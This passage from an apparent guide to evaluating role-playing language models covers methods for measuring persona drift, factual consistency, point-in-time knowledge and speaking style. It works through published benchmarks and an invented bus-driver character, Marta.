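The researchers had three annotators hold 50-round conversations with five models across eight characters, then checked how often automatic scores ranked pairs of models in the same order as the annotators did. The full DynSess method scores whole conversations, adding or subtracting points for specific behaviours such as repetition or loss of persona. It agreed with the annotators on 83% of comparisons for interactive ability and 67% for role consistency. Without the detailed rubric, agreement fell to 73% and 63%. When the grader also scored single replies instead of whole conversations, it fell to 20% and 43%.

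Reply-by-reply scoring, at 20%, did much worse than guessing. It mostly reversed the human ranking, as it would if it rewarded habits that become annoying with repetition. The exact figures are less certain, because five models form only ten pairs and the researchers had tuned the full rubric's weights on conversations with human ratings. But the drop from 73% to 20% does not depend on that tuning.

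The automatic scores agreed most closely with humans at about ten rounds of conversation. Agreement then declined, which Zhang, Tang and colleagues attribute to model graders' difficulty with long texts. One compromise is to grade a long conversation in blocks of about ten rounds, then check separately for repetition and contradictions between blocks.

### How to measure drift

*Drift* is the gradual loss of the persona over a conversation, often as the model returns to its default assistant voice. Marta might describe night driving as "Quiet. Then the pubs shut" in round 2 but offer a passenger three tips for better sleep in round 40.

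Measuring drift requires the same test questions in early, middle and late rounds. If Marta gets a question about her daughter in round 2 and one about pension law in round 40, a lower score in round 40 may only mean that the question was harder. But repeating a question within one conversation doesn't work, because Marta could rightly reply that she has already been asked it.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) generate a long conversation, then ask the model the same questions using copies of it cut at ten evenly spaced points. The answers never enter the conversation itself, so they cannot influence one another. If S(k) is the average score on the questions after k rounds, drift is S(k) − S(0), where S(0) is the score with no conversation. A negative result means the performance has got worse.

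Another method rates whatever the character says at each stage on the same items. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had models play students with ADHD who tell a friend about their school day. After every two rounds, four model graders rated the latest messages for the same 18 symptoms, each from 0 to 3. The graders did not see the persona's instructions, so the instructions could not bias them toward finding symptoms. The weakness of this method is that the topic still changes, so a student may show fewer symptoms only because the conversation has moved from lessons to lunch.

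A third option is to measure change without judging quality. *SPASM* (2026) describes a test with questions about the persona's concerns, emotions and motivation, asked before and during a conversation. The test converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates the distance from the first answer. This takes little computation, but it treats every change as drift. Marta's worries *should* change when she loses her job, so her repeated questions should cover things the job loss doesn't affect, such as her late husband or how she talks to passengers.

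The middle measurement matters because drift need not be steady, and first and last scores alone can't show when it happened. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models for changes in their usual assistant manner during long coding sessions and found that the changes often appeared early and did not keep growing.

### What happens to a role over 100 rounds

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seven models on eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and the computer HAL 9000. They used two kinds of conversation, each a little over 100 rounds long. In one, an interviewer asked about the character's life and opinions. In the other, a user made ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a four-day itinerary for Lyon. They ran each conversation twice, with the messages in a different order each time, so that difficult stretches would not always fall in the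 same place.

A model grader scored the characters' knowledge, style and avoidance of out-of-character remarks from 1 to 5. All three scores fell in both kinds of conversation, and they fell more steeply with ordinary requests. Answers to the repeated questions about the characters' lives and expertise also got worse, by similar amounts in both.

The models mostly reverted from their characters to the assistant. In a personality interview, their answers moved away from the character's known traits and towards those of the same model with no role. Word patterns that distinguished a model in character from the same model out of character, such as Gaston's "Magnificent", were 41% less frequent by the end. A model playing the witch Mary Sibley readily gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show when there was no earlier conversation, but refused after 102 rounds.

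Every conversation fitted well within the amount of text the models could process. Larger models drifted less but still drifted. The grader's scores were reasonably sound. On a sample of 50 messages, 94% of its scores were within one point of a researcher's rating, though only 64% matched exactly.

These conversations are much longer than most real ones. According to the paper, 100 rounds is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot use. The first few cuts are therefore the most relevant for most products.

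Some models perform better than others late in a long conversation. In RMTBench, Mistral-Large's average score fell from 75.0 in the first five rounds to 65.3 in the last five of 28, while ChatGPT-4o's rose from 77.6 to 81.8. The questions changed from round to round, so neither trend measures drift on its own. But both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty alone doesn't easily explain the difference between their trends.

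Comparing a model's replies with human-written ones is another way to check whether the later part of a conversation is simply harder. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) used a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to write an alternative to each of a character's 23 scripted replies in a training company's negotiation exercise. Thirty-eight people rated the two versions. Average quality was similar, but the human-written replies improved slightly as the exercise went on, while the model's got worse. The two trends differed by 0.029 points per exchange on a five-point scale, or about 0.6 points over the whole exercise.

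When raters chose directly, however, their preference for the human-written line did not grow significantly over time, though most of them preferred it in 20 of the 23 exchanges. In three further exercises graded by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gap in quality again appeared to widen, but this could have been chance (p = 0.067). The study is good evidence that people preferred the human script but weaker evidence of drift, and it covers only one small model.

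### The pull of the assistant's voice

Leins and colleagues discuss one proposed explanation for why characters fade as a conversation grows, which is that the profile has less influence because it makes up less and less of the text the model is processing. The character turns into an assistant in particular because that is the voice the model learned in training.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this voice inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. In all three models, the largest difference between roles ran from those such as bard and ghost to those such as consultant and reviewer. The default assistant was almost at the consultant end. When the researchers shifted a model's activations slightly away from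 that end, the model became more likely to take on a role completely.

In Llama, the traits closest to the default assistant included patient, diplomatic and supportive, while sarcastic and irreverent were among the furthest. Marta's dry manner is therefore probably far from Llama's default, and the cheerful Marta who thanks her manager for the news is close to it.

The same study found that coding help and other practical tasks kept models in their assistant voice, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. This supports the finding that characters fade faster when users ask for recipes and itineraries, but only indirectly, because Lu, Gallagher and colleagues mainly studied how models leave the assistant voice. An assigned character may return to that voice in a different way.

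A simulated partner can also drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Luz de Araujo and colleagues object that tests with two models mix the effect of length with the models' effect on each other. If the depot manager becomes warm and helpful by round 15, Marta may only be following him. A grader should therefore check the partner's lines too. A second run with pre-written lines can show whether Marta still drifts without his influence.

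### Reminders, and a drift test for Marta

Developers can reduce drift by reminding the model of its role. Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 14 rounds, using four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Repeating the full profile reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. Reminding the model only after drift appeared worked no better than reminding it on a fixed schedule. In the most effective method, another model compared the student's current behaviour with its behaviour at the start of the conversation and wrote a specific correction. This reduced drift by 87%, but the corrections targeted the same 18 symptoms that the graders were scoring, so overall performance may have improved less.

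No method removed drift completely. A tester should use the same reminders as the finished product, because extra ones would make the model look steadier in testing than it will be in use.

Marta's drift test could be a 30-round conversation with a passenger on the night bus. The passenger should ask for practical help as well as chat, since practical requests seem to make a role harder to maintain. The tester saves a copy of the conversation after rounds 5, 15 and 30, then continues each copy separately with the same three prompts. To test facts, the tester has the passenger ask, "Does your husband mind you working nights?" To test style, the passenger asks what it's like to drive at night. To test reactions, the tester has an inspector get on and ask Marta to sign an incident report that he has already filled in.

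These scores out of five are invented:

| Component | After round 5 | After round 15 | After round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona facts | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expression style | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Reactions | 4 | 4 | 3 |

After 30 rounds, the model's replies are still consistent with Ray's death but have largely stopped sounding like his widow's. The average of 4.1 doesn't show this decline. One conversation could produce this result by chance, so the tester should repeat it with several passengers before attributing the decline to the model.

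## Scoring the character's facts

If Marta gets her route right but forgets that her husband is dead, a grader who gives one overall score for persona facts might give her 3 out of 5. A grader who checks each claim separately can identify the mistake, and a second grader can check that verdict against the profile.

### Checking a reply claim by claim

Suppose a passenger asks Marta whether she has always driven buses. The model replies, "Twenty-four years on the 9. School canteen before that. Ray did my sandwiches in those days. Now Lena emails me the rota."

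The grader splits the character's reply into claims that can each be true or false on their own, finds the line of the profile relevant to each one, and gives each claim one of three labels.

| Claim | What the profile has | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She has driven the number 9 for 24 years | The same fact | Supported |
| She worked in a school canteen before that | Nothing about earlier jobs | Not covered |
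| Ray made her sandwiches | Only his name, their marriage and his death | Not covered |
| Lena emails her the rota | Marta does not use email | Contradicted |

The grader should also record claims that are only implied. If Marta says that Ray is waiting up for her, she implies that he is alive. A claim that follows from the profile by simple arithmetic, such as that she started on the route at about 34, counts as supported.

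The last step is to compare claims from the whole conversation with each other, since two claims that the profile doesn't cover can still conflict. For example, Marta might say in round 3 that she worked in a school canteen and in round 12 that she spent the same years working in a bakery. The scorer can keep a list of claims sorted by subject (family, work, home, dates) and compare each new claim only with those under the same subject. Comparing every pair takes too long, because 40 claims make 780 pairs.

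In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach on personality traits. GPT-4o scored each sentence of essays, interview answers and social media posts from 1 to 5 for the trait in question. In one example, a model had to write about its day as someone neither introverted nor extroverted. One essay was even-tempered throughout, while another swung between loving company and wanting to be alone. Both essays have a neutral average, so to distinguish them the researchers also measured how much the sentence scores varied within a reply. Their internal consistency measure is 1 when every sentence gets the same score and 0 when half get a 1 and half get a 5.

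Scoring accuracy by sentence instead of by whole reply hardly changed the result, as the two scores correlated at 0.91. Internal consistency correlated with whole-reply accuracy at only 0.40, so the extra work of splitting the text added information there. Even a sentence can be too large a unit for scoring facts. "My husband Ray drives me in" gets the husband's name right but implies that he is alive, when he died in 2019.

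### Invented details, lies and secrets

A ten-line profile leaves out most of a character's life, so the grader should not count the school canteen or the sandwiches for or against the model. If the grader treated them as errors, it would mark three of Marta's four claims wrong, and a model would score best by refusing to talk about anything outside its profile.

The grader still needs a way to object to invented details that don't fit the character. The profile doesn't rule out winters in Monaco, but they are hard to believe of a bus driver who turns down a trip to Spain because she has a garden. An "implausible" flag works well for such details. It should be scored separately from contradictions because it depends on the grader's judgement, and two graders will agree on it less often.

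Invented facts can also change from one conversation to the next. Shin and colleagues gave models the same prompt 30 times and measured how much the sentence scores varied between replies. A tester can test facts in a similar way by asking Marta about her previous job in ten new conversations. Ten different answers don't matter in a one-off training exercise, but a returning user would notice. Adding the missing fact to the profile fixes this.

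Lies are harder to score because a character can contradict the profile on purpose. Peng and Shang (2024), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing*, invented a spy called Eve, whose profile includes both her real job and her public cover as a cybersecurity consultant. If a stranger asks about her job and she gives the cover story, her answer contradicts the statement about her real job and agrees with the one about her cover. The grader has to judge the answer by what Eve would tell that listener.

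Most profiles don't list the lies a character will tell. Suppose a drunk passenger bothers Marta at one in the morning, and she tells him that her husband is waiting up for her. The model may have forgotten that Ray is dead, or Marta may be lying to get rid of the passenger. The tester can check by having a colleague Marta trusts ask about Ray later in the conversation. If she speaks of him as dead, the earlier line was probably a lie. Without such a check, the fairest label is "unresolved".

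A true claim can also be an error if the character couldn't know it yet. For example, Marta might tell a passenger that the number 9 is closing before she has learned this herself. A grader who only matches claims to the profile will label this one "supported". The grader therefore needs to check both whether each claim is true and whether Marta could know it at that point.

Peng and Shang show how much the second check depends on the profile. When their Spartacus character was asked to recommend books on C++, he did so in the manner of an experienced warrior. After they added a statement to his profile that he had no idea of modern technology, he said he couldn't help. They consider both replies faithful, each to its own profile. That is reasonable by the standard of fidelity, but by the standard of realism, a Roman gladiator who knows C++ is wrong even if the profile doesn't rule it out.

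### A score that counts omissions

Checking claims covers only what the character says, so it misses facts she should have mentioned. Peng and Shang's active-passive constraint (APC) score starts from the profile instead. Each profile statement relevant to the question is an *active* constraint, which the reply should reflect. The other statements are *passive* constraints, which the reply only has to avoid contradicting.

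In simplified notation, the score is

APC = Σ [ g × e + (1 − g) × n ]

The sum runs over all statements in the profile. For each statement, g is the probability that it is relevant to the question, e is the probability that the reply follows from it, and n is the probability that the reply does not contradict it. Small trained classifiers or GPT-4 supply these values.

Taken literally, e is too strict. A reply that mentions two facts doesn't follow from either fact alone, so it would fail on both. In the paper's own explanations, the reply only has to include the statement's information. The example below uses this looser reading.

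Most of a profile is irrelevant to any one question, so a bland reply collects many points just by contradicting nothing. When a small model, Gemma 7B, played Eve without seeing her profile, it scored 14.2 out of a possible 30, although human graders gave it only 2.0 out of 10. The researchers therefore subtract what a completely neutral reply would earn:

ΔAPC = APC − Σ (1 − g)

A colleague says to Marta, "What's your email? I'll send you the invitation. Bring your husband!" The model replies, "Don't use email. Put it on the noticeboard. I'm on days, so I'll come after work." The probabilities here are invented.

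| Profile statement | g (relevant) | e (reflected) | n (not contradicted) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She does not use email | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| Her husband, Ray, died in 2019 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| She left school at 16 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| She has driven the number 9 for 24 years | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| She works the night shift | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

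The contributions add up to 3.01, slightly less than the 3.10 a neutral reply would score, so ΔAPC is −0.09. If e for Ray's death rose to 0.9, "Don't use email. And it's just me, now Ray's gone" would score 4.63, giving a ΔAPC of 1.53.

The example also shows a flaw in the formula. Marta loses 0.90 points for mixing up her shifts. If she had also offered to bring Ray, her dead husband, to the party, she would have lost only another 0.20, because a reply that ignores a relevant fact already loses most of the points for it. Offering to bring him is surely the worse mistake, so the tester should list contradictions separately, whatever the total.

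The score also penalizes quiet characters like Marta, so it is fairer to score the whole exchange, including the colleague's follow-up question about her husband. Peng and Shang acknowledge that the score also simplifies by weighting every statement equally and counting near-duplicates twice.

Human graders rated seven role-playing systems, each of which played three invented characters and answered ten questions as each. For Eve, who has 30 profile statements, GPT-4's APC scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.99. When GPT-4 instead gave a single overall score, using the same written criteria as the human graders, the correlation was 0.81, partly because GPT-4 overlooked missing information. For a character with only eight statements, the correlations were 0.97 for APC and 0.92 for the overall score. With seven systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation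 by about 0.04, so this 0.05 gap means little. The gap for Eve is harder to dismiss and suggests that checking statements one by one matters most when the profile is long.

### What the character can know yet

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *TimeChara*, coined the term "point-in-time role-playing" for playing a character at a fixed moment in a story. Earlier tests had put questions from another era, such as asking Beethoven about the programming language Python. These are fairly easy to spot. TimeChara's 10,895 questions come from the character's own story, so a model that knows how the series ends has to keep it to itself. The 14 characters come from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, and the questions are of four types:

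- *Future:* first-year Harry hears a question about his wife.
- *Past, absent:* an interviewer asks Hermione whether she saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak at Christmas. She wasn't there.
- *Past, present:* Ron, who was there, gets the same question.
- *General past knowledge:* second-year Harry has to explain who Dobby is. Some of these questions contain a false premise, such as how Harry came to join Slytherin, when he is in Gryffindor.

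Marta's profile allows similar questions. A future question would be how she reacted to the closure of the number 9, and a false-premise question might be why she signed the 2023 rota on the spot.

GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was consistent with what the character knew at the time. For each reply, it was given a label stating the relevant facts, such as "Hermione was absent". On 300 replies that the researchers also marked by hand, graders with these labels were more accurate than graders that relied on their memory of the books.

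The table shows the percentage of consistent replies from GPT-4o on a sample of 600 questions. Both versions included an instruction not to mention future events. In the second, the model first worked out when the event happened and whether the character was there, then received a hint based on its answer.

| Question type | Instruction only | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Future | 46.0 | 94.5 |
| Past, absent | 74.0 | 84.0 |
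| Past, present | 90.0 | 83.0 |
| General past knowledge | 65.5 | 68.5 |
| All questions | 64.5 | 82.2 |

GPT-4o is long out of date, so the percentages don't show how well current models would do. The breakdown is still worth copying, because the average of 64.5 doesn't show the difference between remembering the past and keeping quiet about the future. The hints also caused some errors, because they sometimes placed an event wrongly and the character then denied something he had seen.

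GPT-4 Turbo also rated how well each reply showed the character's personality on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4o's average fell from 6.26 to 6.02 with the hints. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the grader favoured characters who talked freely, including about things they couldn't know. "I don't know what you mean" shows little personality, but it may be the only correct answer. Scoring facts separately from style prevents a lively reply from making up for knowledge the character shouldn't have.

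### When the character changes

A character's values and relationships can change during a story, so a profile that is accurate in chapter 3 may be wrong by chapter 30. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) test for this in *ARCANE*. They used language models to trace how 87 characters from 19 novels develop. Harry Potter, for example, goes from wanting to punish people to being able to forgive them. They call each development an *arc* and divide it into phases, each covering a range of chapters.

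Each test gives the character the same scenario in every phase. In one test, a former bully returns after ten years and asks for help. Harry should refuse in the early phase, hesitate in the middle phase and agree in the late phase, so a model that always plays Harry the same way will get some phases wrong. TimeChara would test only whether Harry knew about the events that had changed him.

The dataset has 570 arcs and 4,854 tests. Some scenarios come from the novel, some are new situations in the novel's world, and some take place in another era altogether. The main evaluation used 1,754 tests from five novels, after human annotators had accepted 205 of 223 proposed arcs. A model grader compared each reply with a reference action and thought for that phase, and gave four scores from 1 to 100:

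- *Action fidelity:* how well the character's action matches the reference action.
- *Reasoning fidelity:* how well the character's reasoning matches the reference thought.
- *Reasoning-action fit:* whether the reference thought would plausibly lead to the character's action.
- *Trajectory fidelity:* whether the replies, taken together, change in the right direction and in the right way from phase to phase.

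Song and colleagues tested six models, each with six kinds of background information. Every model did best with the character's arc up to the current chapter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, averaged 52.4 with only the character's name and the chapter, 57.7 with the best of the other backgrounds, and 62.4 with the arc. The arc's lead over the best alternative was only 0.5 points for scenes from the novel, since a model can look up what happened, but 7.7 points in other eras, where there is nothing to look up.

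The gain may be partly circular, because the same set of models wrote both the arcs and the reference replies. A model that reads the arc could score well by adopting those models' interpretation of the character. Song and colleagues acknowledge that only human readers can check that interpretation against the character. They did rule out that the format alone helps. When they substituted another character's arc, two of the three models did no better than they did with no background.

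When given a note that named only the character's line of development and current phase, two general-purpose models scored within 2.6 points of their scores with the full arc. The note was about a fortieth as long as the full arc, so one dated line in the profile may be enough for a character who changes.

The trajectory score shows how little some models' replies change between phases. The researchers reversed the order of the replies, so that a character's late replies were compared with the early references. The score fell 23.0 points for a model they had trained on other novels, but only 6.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With such a small drop, DeepSeek's replies must have been fairly similar from start to finish.

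Three annotators checked the grader on 70 tests, and a majority found its verdict plausible in 87.1% of them. They also rescored a subset, and their scores correlated with the grader's at 0.96. The correlation is weak evidence because they could see the grader's scores as they worked.

### Why a count of contradictions is not enough

A model can avoid contradictions by giving answers that any character could give. If Marta answers every question with "Suppose so", nothing she says will contradict her profile.

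Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) found something similar in simulated users with *PersonaCUABench*, a benchmark for agents that operate a web browser on a person's behalf. GPT-5.6-terra plays the person, using one of 44 profiles with 37 attributes each. To check the role-play, a model grader read only the simulated user's messages and rated each of 11 profile dimensions as clearly expressed, weakly expressed, not expressed or contradicted.

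Of 2,664 runs, 11.1% contained a contradiction. This low rate may not be a good result, because the messages clearly expressed an average of only 15.4% of the 11 dimensions, or fewer than two. In a third of the runs, they clearly expressed none. Of the 329 contradictions, 168 were the same conflict, in which experts whose profile called for every detail asked for a brief answer. A developer could probably remove about half the contradictions by fixing that one problem.

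Some of the missing expression is reasonable. The grader found no sign of the user's accessibility needs in 95% of its ratings and no sign of their device in 82%, but someone ordering a pizza has little reason to mention either. Unlike the APC score, the audit doesn't account for relevance, so it can't distinguish details the model should have expressed from those it had good reason to leave out. Still, the prompt told the model to write so that a stranger could tell from the message alone what kind of person had sent it, and a run that clearly expresses none of the user's traits has failed to do that.

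The audit's main figure is moderately reliable. Two human annotators agreed with the grader in 88% and 91% of cases on whether a dimension was clearly expressed. Agreement fell to 65% and 73% when they also had to distinguish weak expression from none. A tester who copies this method should therefore rely mainly on the "clearly expressed" count.

### Reciting the profile

If a developer rewards a model for expressing its character's facts, the model may start announcing them. Marta's first reply to her depot manager did this, fitting her 24 years, the number 9 and Lena into three sentences. The *PersonaCUABench* prompt forbids the simulated user from listing its profile or saying things like "I am risk-averse".

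The APC score doesn't detect recitation and can rise because of it. If Marta added "Left school at 16. Twenty-four years on the 9, always nights" to her good reply about the party, her score could rise from 4.63 to 4.83, although these facts have nothing to do with the invitation.

When Song and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to speak in the first person as a literary character, it began to add names and places from the novels where they didn't belong, such as Voldemort's name in a city transport hub. In scenarios set in another era, the share of tests with source-specific references rose from 4% to 54%. The model's average score across all three kinds of scenario fell from 53.8 to 50.0, but a grader who only counted correct references to the source would have seen an improvement.

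The grader can spot recitation by checking whether the question called for the fact and whether the listener already knew it. Marta might tell a new passenger that she has a daughter, but she has no reason to tell Lena. People do volunteer things about themselves, so unprompted facts are a concern only when they are frequent, especially if the same few keep coming back.

The following invented counts are for three performances of Marta in the same ten-round conversation, where she has eight natural openings to show a fact from her profile.

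| Performance | Contradictions | Relevant facts shown | Unprompted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 of 8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 8 of 8 | 11 |
| C | 1 | 6 of 8 | 2 |

C comes last if we count only contradictions. But C sounds like a particular woman who got one thing wrong, while A could be any bus driver and B is reading out her file. C is the best of the three if the error was the name of her daughter's town, but if she said that Ray was at home cooking dinner, and she wasn't lying, the tester should report a serious fault.

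## Scoring the character's way of speaking

A grader can score expression style by comparing a reply with the character's profile and samples of their speech, then judging whether it sounds like the same person. A program can instead count features of the text, such as sentence length or hedges ("maybe", "I think").

Marta's profile calls for short, plain sentences. Her cheerful reply to the depot manager averages 12.7 words per sentence, while "Twenty-four years. And you tell me over the phone" averages 4.5. Here the better reply has the lower average, but a reply can have short sentences and still sound nothing like her. "Thank you for this. I understand change. I'm excited now. Lena will help!" averages just over three words per sentence. Any reader would notice that it sounds wrong, but two readers might disagree about how many points to take off, whereas a program gives the same count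 every time.

### Comparing a reply with sample speech

*EvolvingWorld*, which simulates scenes from novels, has a detailed rubric for speaking style. A language model acts as the judge and applies three criteria:

- *Style markers:* the character uses the vocabulary, sentence patterns and verbal habits found in the profile and the book.
- *Emotional tone:* a cynic sounds cynical, and nobody sounds helpful or moralising unless that is their personality.
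- *Naturalness:* the lines sound like something a person with this background would say, with hesitations and unfinished thoughts where they fit.

The judge reads the profile, notes on the character's current state of mind, and passages of the character's speech from the original book. Its instructions cover both obvious and subtle signs of machine writing, such as a street-tough character saying "That's a really valid point". The judge is also instructed not to reward length, so a terse character like Marta doesn't lose points for short replies. The tone criterion overlaps with what the character feels, so a tester who wants to score style alone should grade attitude separately from wording.

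Each score starts at 50. The judge adds 1 to 10 points for each merit and subtracts 1 to 10 for each fault, keeping the total between 0 and 100. In an invented example, Marta's cheerful reply might lose 9 points for its customer-service tone, 6 for long sentences and 4 for the exclamation mark, which leaves 31. "Twenty-four years. And you tell me over the phone" might gain 9 for plainness and 8 for its dry reproach, for a total of 67. That score is low for a very good line because two sentences offer few separate merits to list. The scale works better for whole scenes, which is how *EvolvingWorld* uses it.

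All ten models the researchers ran through commercial services scored lower for style than for fidelity to the profile. GPT-4o, for example, scored 54.1 for style and 71.5 for profile fidelity. Style may be harder to get right than facts, or the judge may score style more strictly.

The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 received 96.7 for style from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 87.0 from GPT-5.1 and 80.5 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. People and the main judge preferred the same model in all 60 comparisons of character consistency. But that score combines style with two other qualities, and most of the comparisons were lopsided.

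### Writing a style as a set of rates

Counting works best when the profile specifies what to count. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) tried this at the communications company Dialpad with simulated customers who talk to customer-service agents. They wrote eight personas: the Technophobe and the Tech-Savvy Expert, who differ in how well they know the technology, and the Frustrated Complainer, the Anxious Inquirer, the Social Chatterbox, the Busy Multitasker, the Vague Storyteller and the Methodical Researcher.

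Each persona has two profiles. The first is conventional. It describes the Anxious Inquirer with adjectives such as "hesitant" and "apologetic", a short description and some example phrases, so the model has to work out how such a person talks. The second sets eight features at none, low, medium or high:

- how often the customer asks questions
- message length
- hedging
- politeness markers
- fillers such as "um"
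- words in capitals
- chat acronyms such as "lol"
- how positive or negative the language is

A sociolinguist chose the levels by hand. The second profile also has a backstory, ratings of the customer's mood and confidence, and a list of what the model must and must not do, partly to suppress its assistant voice.

Nine text configurations and one voice model played the customers. They spoke to five agents in fields such as healthcare and real estate, and each persona went through the same five scenarios with each agent. This produced 4,103 usable conversations. The researchers scored only the customers' side, with two measures that don't require a model grader.

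### Can the personas be told apart?

The first measure tests whether two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas. A program joins all the customer's messages in a conversation and breaks them into overlapping fragments of two to four characters, known as character n-grams. "Thanks" contains "th", "tha", "than", "han" and so on. The fragments reflect spelling, word endings and short, common words. The program gives more weight to fragments that appear in fewer conversations, then calculates how similar each pair of conversations is.

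The score is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen same-persona pair is more similar than a randomly chosen different-persona pair. A score of 1 means the measure separates the personas perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

Suppose two same-persona pairs have similarities of 0.80 and 0.70, and two different-persona pairs have 0.75 and 0.60. These numbers are invented. There are four comparisons to make:

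| Same persona | Different personas | Is the same-persona pair more alike? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | No |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | Yes |

Three of the four go the right way, so the AUC is 0.75. A tie would count as half.

A high AUC shows that the personas differ, but they could differ in the wrong way. If the Anxious Inquirer and the Frustrated Complainer swapped voices in every conversation, the AUC would stay the same.

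### Do the personas follow their profiles?

The second measure compares how the personas rank on a speech trait in their profiles with how they rank in the conversations. For example, a persona whose profile calls for more hedging than another's should also hedge more in conversation. Simple rules count questions and capitals and measure message length. Short word lists identify hedges, politeness, fillers and acronyms, and a standard sentiment tool scores how positive the language is.

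Take four invented personas whose profiles set hedging at none, low, medium and high. In conversation, they hedge 1, 3, 2 and 6 times per 100 words. Four personas make six pairs. Five pairs are in the right order, and one is not, because the "low" persona hedges more than the "medium" one. Kendall's tau is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total:

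τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

A score of 1 means that the order is perfect, 0 means no relationship and −1 means that the order is reversed.

Eight personas on four levels will include ties, so the researchers use a version called tau-b:

τ-b = (C − D) / √[(P − S)(P − O)]

C and D are the numbers of correctly and wrongly ordered pairs, and P is the total number of pairs. S is the number of pairs tied in the profiles, and O is the number tied in the observed rates. With no ties, the result is the same as before. If each of the four levels has two personas and all the observed rates differ, a perfect performance scores only 24 / √(24 × 28), or 0.93. The reported scores therefore slightly understate performance.

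Tau uses only the order, so it doesn't measure the size of the differences. If the "high" persona hedged 60 times per 100 words instead of 6, its speech would be very hard to listen to, but the score would still be 0.67.

### What the pilot found

The table shows both measures, averaged over the five agents. "Adjectives" is the conventional profile and "rates" is the one with specified levels.

| Model playing the customer | AUC, adjectives | AUC, rates | Tau-b, adjectives | Tau-b, rates |
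|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.565 | 0.670 | 0.236 | 0.634 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.509 | 0.651 | 0.315 | 0.604 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.449 | 0.636 | 0.153 | 0.573 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.517 | 0.612 | 0.368 | 0.521 |
| GPT-4o Realtime (voice) | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.255 | 0.489 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.483 | 0.593 | 0.194 | 0.428 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.481 | 0.482 | −0.041 | 0.014 |
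| Gemma 4 31B | 0.403 | 0.426 | −0.089 | −0.065 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, low reasoning | 0.408 | 0.423 | −0.042 | −0.032 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.417 | 0.414 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The rates helped all six OpenAI and Anthropic models on both measures. The four Google configurations hardly changed, and their AUC stayed below 0.5. Model size did not reliably predict performance, since the small Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 5 and came close to Claude Opus 5.

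Konnelly and colleagues attribute the Google results to differences between model families. They may be right, but neither profile had any measurable effect on fillers or acronyms in any of the four configurations. A technical fault that kept the profiles from reaching the models would produce much the same results, so it is worth ruling out before concluding that these models cannot play a role.

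The biggest gains were in habits that assistants normally lack. For GPT-5 mini, tau-b rose from 0 to 0.84 for acronyms, from −0.13 to 0.49 for capitals and from 0.07 to 0.68 for hedging. For politeness, which assistants already show often, it rose only from 0.60 to 0.74.

The rates account for only part of the improvement. When the researchers removed the list of commands from GPT-5 mini's profile, tau-b fell from 0.62 to 0.49 and AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.52. With adjectives, the scores were 0.18 and 0.45. So without the commands, the new profile kept about 70% of its gain over adjectives in following the specified style, but only a third of its gain in making personas distinct. A tester who writes rates into a profile should also tell the model which assistant habits to drop.

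Two annotators compared ten pairs of transcripts per model. They mostly preferred the rate-based customers for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which fits the measures. But they also leaned towards the rate-based customers for Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning, where AUC had barely changed. The sample is too small to show whether the annotators or AUC was right.

This pilot covered only customer service on one platform, with five conversations per persona for each agent. The results for individual agents overlap, so the case for the new profiles rests on the gain appearing across all five agents. The study also included no real customers. A high score means that a simulated customer fits the sociolinguist's plan, but it doesn't show that the simulation speaks like a real customer.

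### Topic mistaken for style

Two calls about a late bus will share many words even if different people make them, so a measure based on short strings of characters can count a shared topic as a shared voice. Konnelly and colleagues gave every persona the same scenarios and argue that this cancels out the effect of topic, though it probably doesn't do so completely.

Each persona plays each of an agent's scenarios once, so two conversations by the same persona never share a scenario, but one in five pairs from different personas do. If a model ignored its persona, the pairs that share a scenario would be the most alike. Same-persona pairs would then be less alike than different-persona pairs in that fifth of the comparisons and more alike in about half of the rest, so the AUC would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

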